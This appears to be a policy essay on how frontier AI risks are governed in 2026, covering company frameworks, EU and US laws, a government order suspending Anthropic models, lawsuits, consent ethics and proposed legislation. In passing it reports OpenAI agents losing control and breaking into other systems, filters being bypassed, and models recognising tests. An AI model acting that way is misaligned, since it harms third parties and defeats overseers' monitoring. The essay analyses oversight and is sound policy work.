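The framework also describes events that can reopen the assessment of a model covered by the EU's AI Act, including further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or connections to other systems that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. Smaller tests can follow an updated release or any other sign that the risk has changed. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its report on its most capable models.

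OpenAI will not consider an update necessary in three cases: if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe to, or safer than, another under the EU's code of practice. The first exception is too generous, because a model can become more dangerous while its capabilities stay the same, for example if attackers find a reliable way around its filters. In the same framework, OpenAI treats the results of one round of tests as a minimum estimate of a model's capabilities, because better tools and techniques may later enable the same model to do more. The second exception is also doubtful, since the older model may stay on sale after the new one comes out.

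The larger weakness is that when a condition is met, OpenAI promises to carry out a new risk assessment and update the report as appropriate, but not to restrict or withdraw the model in the meantime. The general rule against deploying a model with unacceptable risk presumably still applies, but the model can stay on sale until someone concludes that its risk is unacceptable.

A stronger version would attach an action to each condition. For example, if outsiders repeatedly defeated the biological filters, OpenAI could be required to limit access to vetted customers within 24 hours, until the Safety Advisory Group approved the model again. False alarms would sometimes inconvenience customers for a few days. OpenAI already accepts similar disruption in training, where a serious alert is enough to pause the work if staff cannot quickly dismiss it.

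The company would also need to name someone to watch for each condition, and have people other than those who approved the release decide whether to restore access. Publishing the conditions, apart from any details that would help an attacker, would let outsiders notice when one had been met. It would also make it harder for the company to quietly drop an inconvenient condition, though it could still change one openly, as Anthropic did with its promise to keep risks below acceptable levels.

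## Challenges from regulators, courts and the public

Most of the checks described so far rest on rules that a company wrote and can change. Since 2025, large developers have also had to obey government rules, and in November 2026 California asked a court to judge how OpenAI had handled its risks.

### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses such a risk. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must demonstrate their compliance by other means.

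A company that follows the code first identifies the systemic risks from its model. It must always consider weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. It analyses each risk and compares the result, with a safety margin, against criteria it has written and justified. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model, and then reassess the risks. Around the time of release it must send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, what would undermine that conclusion and how it decided to proceed.

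Under the code, the company still writes the criteria for how much risk is too much, but officials independent of the company now receive its reasoning and can act on it. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can test a model itself, impose fines, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe. However, a company does not need permission to launch, so the AI Office, much like OpenAI's board committee, has to notice a problem and step in.

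California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The law makes a company's promises enforceable but largely lets the company choose them, which gives it a reason to promise little or write vaguely. The first public dispute came within weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI rejected the accusation. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If so, Anthropic could break a promise in the policy without necessarily breaking the law.

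New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version negotiated with the governor dropped this ban and resembles California's law.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
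| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can an authority stop a release? | Yes, within the EU | No | No |

### The order that took Claude offline

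The United States has no federal law of this kind, but the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone in June 2026. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the legal basis novel, because the department treated access to a model as an export.

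The government was apparently worried that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, Anthropic said the letter contained no details and that officials had described only a narrow technique for getting the model to fix flaws in a particular codebase. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to other companies would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set by law.

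The order followed a bitter dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That does not prove retaliation, and a real flaw in the safeguards would have justified some response. But without published evidence or a fixed standard, outsiders could not tell whether the order was meant to punish Anthropic or to address a flaw. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks.

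Federal policy has otherwise relied on voluntary promises. In September, six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law at the start of December.

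### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also alleges that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. The complaint relies partly on OpenAI's admission to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times.

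Bonta wants a court order requiring OpenAI to monitor its agents and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation. The order matters more than the fine, which would be about $200,000 for each defendant if each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation. That is a small sum for OpenAI, though a court could count violations in other ways, for instance by counting misleading statements.

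OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Even if the first point is true, it may not be much of a defence. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losses in a storm because their tugs had no working radios, even though few tugs carried them. The judge reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

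California courts generally treat an interference with the public as unreasonable if the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. A judge would therefore have to do something like weigh the risks against the benefits after the event. The state argues that the risks of unsafe testing outweigh its benefits, which is much easier to prove than the same claim about advanced AI as a whole. OpenAI can hardly count future cures as a benefit of poor monitoring if it could have developed the same model with better monitoring. The relevant benefit is the time and money the company saved by using weaker controls, and the monitoring it later introduced added only about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

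The court would also have to decide what OpenAI could have foreseen. People who know that an accident happened tend to exaggerate how predictable it was, and a judge may do the same. The emails two employees sent to executives about poor monitoring are important because they predate the break-in. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

#### Suits that ask for much more

Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they want an immediate ban on each company developing or releasing any system more capable than its best current model. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI,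 Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

These plaintiffs face a harder task than Bonta, who can point to a specific break-in and specific missing controls. The plaintiffs are asking judges to stop future development mainly because of harm it might cause, and a judge would need a way to decide which of two models is "more capable".

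The nonprofits also quote the companies' own warnings as evidence. This is fair, since few people know the risks better, but it gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer Risk Reports. Laws that require disclosure, such as those in Europe and California, reduce this problem because a company cannot protect itself by staying silent.

### The argument from consent

Phil Aroneanu, who runs one of the nonprofits, wants a freeze until "the American people have a say and a stake" in AI's future (Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*). The strongest philosophical support for his demand is an argument from consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably help. Likewise, a company may not expose people to a catastrophe they never agreed to risk, however much good it expects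 to do. This objection is about who had the right to decide, so a better estimate of the benefits would not resolve it.

Some philosophers would allow people to impose risks if they compensate those they harm, an idea Robert Nozick explores in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Compensation works fairly well when a factory damages its neighbours' crops, but it fails when a disaster leaves few survivors to compensate, and it may fail for much smaller disasters too. Anthropic warned in a securities filing, which the nonprofits cite, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

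Companies and their defenders have three main replies.

**All large technologies impose risk.** Drivers slightly endanger pedestrians and can't ask each one for permission. A strict rule of consent would forbid driving, flying and most of modern life. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but allows others to override it if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving usually meets this condition for pedestrians, since they also rely on ambulances and deliveries.

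Hansson's test gives a different result from a cost-benefit calculation. Suppose a new model adds 1 in a million to everyone's yearly chance of dying, and the medicines it helps to discover reduce that chance by 5 in a million for the half of the world that can afford them. The average risk falls by 1.5 in a million, so the model passes a cost-benefit test. But the other half of the world gets the added risk and no medicine, so for them the model fails Hansson's test unless somebody shares the benefits.

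**Delay also causes deaths.** Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Patients who die waiting for a cure did not agree to the wait either. This is a serious harm, but many people think endangering someone is worse than failing to rescue them. Societies already accept some deaths from delay when they make drug companies complete their trials. A delay can also end as soon as it looks mistaken.

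**Elected governments may authorise the risk.** This seems the best of the three replies. It replaces everyone's individual agreement, which nobody could obtain, with a decision that people can influence and later reverse. Governments license nuclear power stations on this basis. However, a company cannot claim such permission merely because no law forbids what it is doing. Even if Congress explicitly authorised the risk, it would not represent most of the people an engineered pandemic could kill, because Americans are about 4% of the world's population.

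The consent argument therefore shows that a company's own weighing of risks and benefits, even a careful and honest one, doesn't give it enough authority to take the largest risks, though this doesn't mean companies must stop developing AI.

### What people say they would accept

People seem to care a good deal about whether they chose a risk. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared death rates from various activities and estimated that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. But people can put up with a risk without finding it acceptable. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies, and the respondents tended to think existing risks were too high.

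Surveys about AI have mostly asked about speed and regulation. The Pew Research Center surveyed the public and AI experts for a 2025 report. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled development of superintelligence, polled Americans in autumn 2025. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

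| Survey | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 5,410 US adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts | Is the greater worry that government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | Not far enough: 58% of the public and 56% of experts |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults | How should developers approach superhuman AI? | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% said as fast as possible |
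| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers, from a survey of 2,778 | What rate of AI progress over five years would make you most optimistic about humanity's future? | Slower 35%, current speed 27%, faster 38% |

The gap between the second and third rows may be due as much to the questions asked as to who answered them. People offered the choice of waiting until a technology is "proven safe" can choose it without thinking about what they would lose by waiting. Grace asked researchers to consider the whole future, benefits included, and they split almost evenly. They still took the danger seriously, since the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad.

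All three surveys came before the incidents of 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll that month said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That answer could reflect anger about electricity prices or fear of a pandemic. None of the pollsters asked people what chance of catastrophe they would accept for a stated benefit, which is the judgement companies make on their behalf.

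### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Some critics suspect that talk of danger is advertising, and also think that leading companies want strict rules because these keep out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that only companies with large legal teams could comply with Amodei's proposals, so established firms would write the rules and shut out newcomers (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). He also objects that Amodei, who worries at length about controlling AI, ignores the need to control the officials who could switch it off.

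The second objection is stronger, and the June order supports it. The order also shows that caution can remove protection, because organisations that defend critical infrastructure lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks before the government restored it for some of them.

The charge about competition is partly right. The framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Most start-ups would be exempt. But the rules could still slow a challenger more than a larger company, even if nobody designed them to. If complying cost $50 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a challenger that had just reached $500 million, and 0.1% for a company earning $50 billion.

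Marketing is a less convincing explanation for companies' warnings now that those warnings appear in lawsuits against them. A self-interested company could also call loudly for regulation while making sure that the resulting law barely restricts it. Anthropic's lobbying in October gave critics some evidence of this.

### Proposals for a law

Four proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 differ most in who could stop a model and how strong the evidence would have to be.

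| Proposal | Testing | Power to block a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | A stronger federal centre for evaluating models | Not among its three main elements | Congress adopts their content, then overrides them |
| Anthropic's framework, June | Compulsory tests by qualified third parties | Government can block or deter release if the risk is unacceptable | States keep full authority unless there is a strong federal law |
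| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Only a federal judge, at the department's request, for a foreseeable and imminent danger | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Amodei's five principles, November | Government agencies or licensed evaluators | Authorities can block training or release if capabilities pass a limit without matching safeguards | States can go further in most areas |

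The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's alternative as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act into federal law and then prevent states from adding their own. The plan also includes defences against biological and cyber attacks. It would give companies one set of rules, but those rules would mostly require disclosure.

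In June, Amodei wanted AI models treated like aircraft, which regulators test before anyone may fly them. The draft bill Anthropic circulated in October was much weaker. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, it would have let the government act only against a danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping control. The bill would also have prevented another order like June's by requiring the Commerce Department to get a judge's approval and barring any other agency from acting alone.

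The word "imminent" is the main problem. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a million deaths has an expected toll of 1,000 lives, yet government lawyers would struggle to convince a judge that the deaths were imminent. As at Thiokol before the Challenger launch, the people who wanted to stop would have to prove the danger. Treating models like aircraft would put the burden of proof on the developer, where it belongs for the most dangerous models, since the developer holds most of the evidence. The company could still appeal to a judge, which would protect it from political favouritism, but the model would stay off sale in the meantime.

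The five principles Amodei published on November 30 return to the stronger position. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or releasing it, and submit to tests by agencies or licensed outsiders. Embedded evaluators and the 60- to 90-day wait for new models would become compulsory, and progress in capabilities would depend on progress in safeguards. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay, companies would also remain liable for harm even if they had followed all the rules.

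Critics have also attacked the principles for not being cautious enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one at a time would give official approval to reckless development, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Some models can recognise when they are being tested, which supports this argument. Approvals could still be useful if evaluators were allowed to answer "we can't tell" and the law treated that answer as a refusal.

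Anthropic's October draft would let companies pay their evaluators directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators who want to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. Funding evaluations through a levy on developers, and having a public agency assign the evaluators, would remove most of that pressure.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees with many of the five principles but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them, because the October draft is the only federal bill it has supported. He was more positive in October, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading AI companies had done, though weaker than the competing FRONTIER Act (The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). Amodei has promised to make passing such a law one of his top priorities. To test Anthropic's commitment, Bullock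 suggests that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and ask the company whether it supports it.

A Senate draft from September would impose a legal duty of care on companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would override state laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until federal rules exist. In the House, Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws and requires audits of AI systems that help build new ones. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but they will have only 56 of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need, and Trump could veto any bill that passes.
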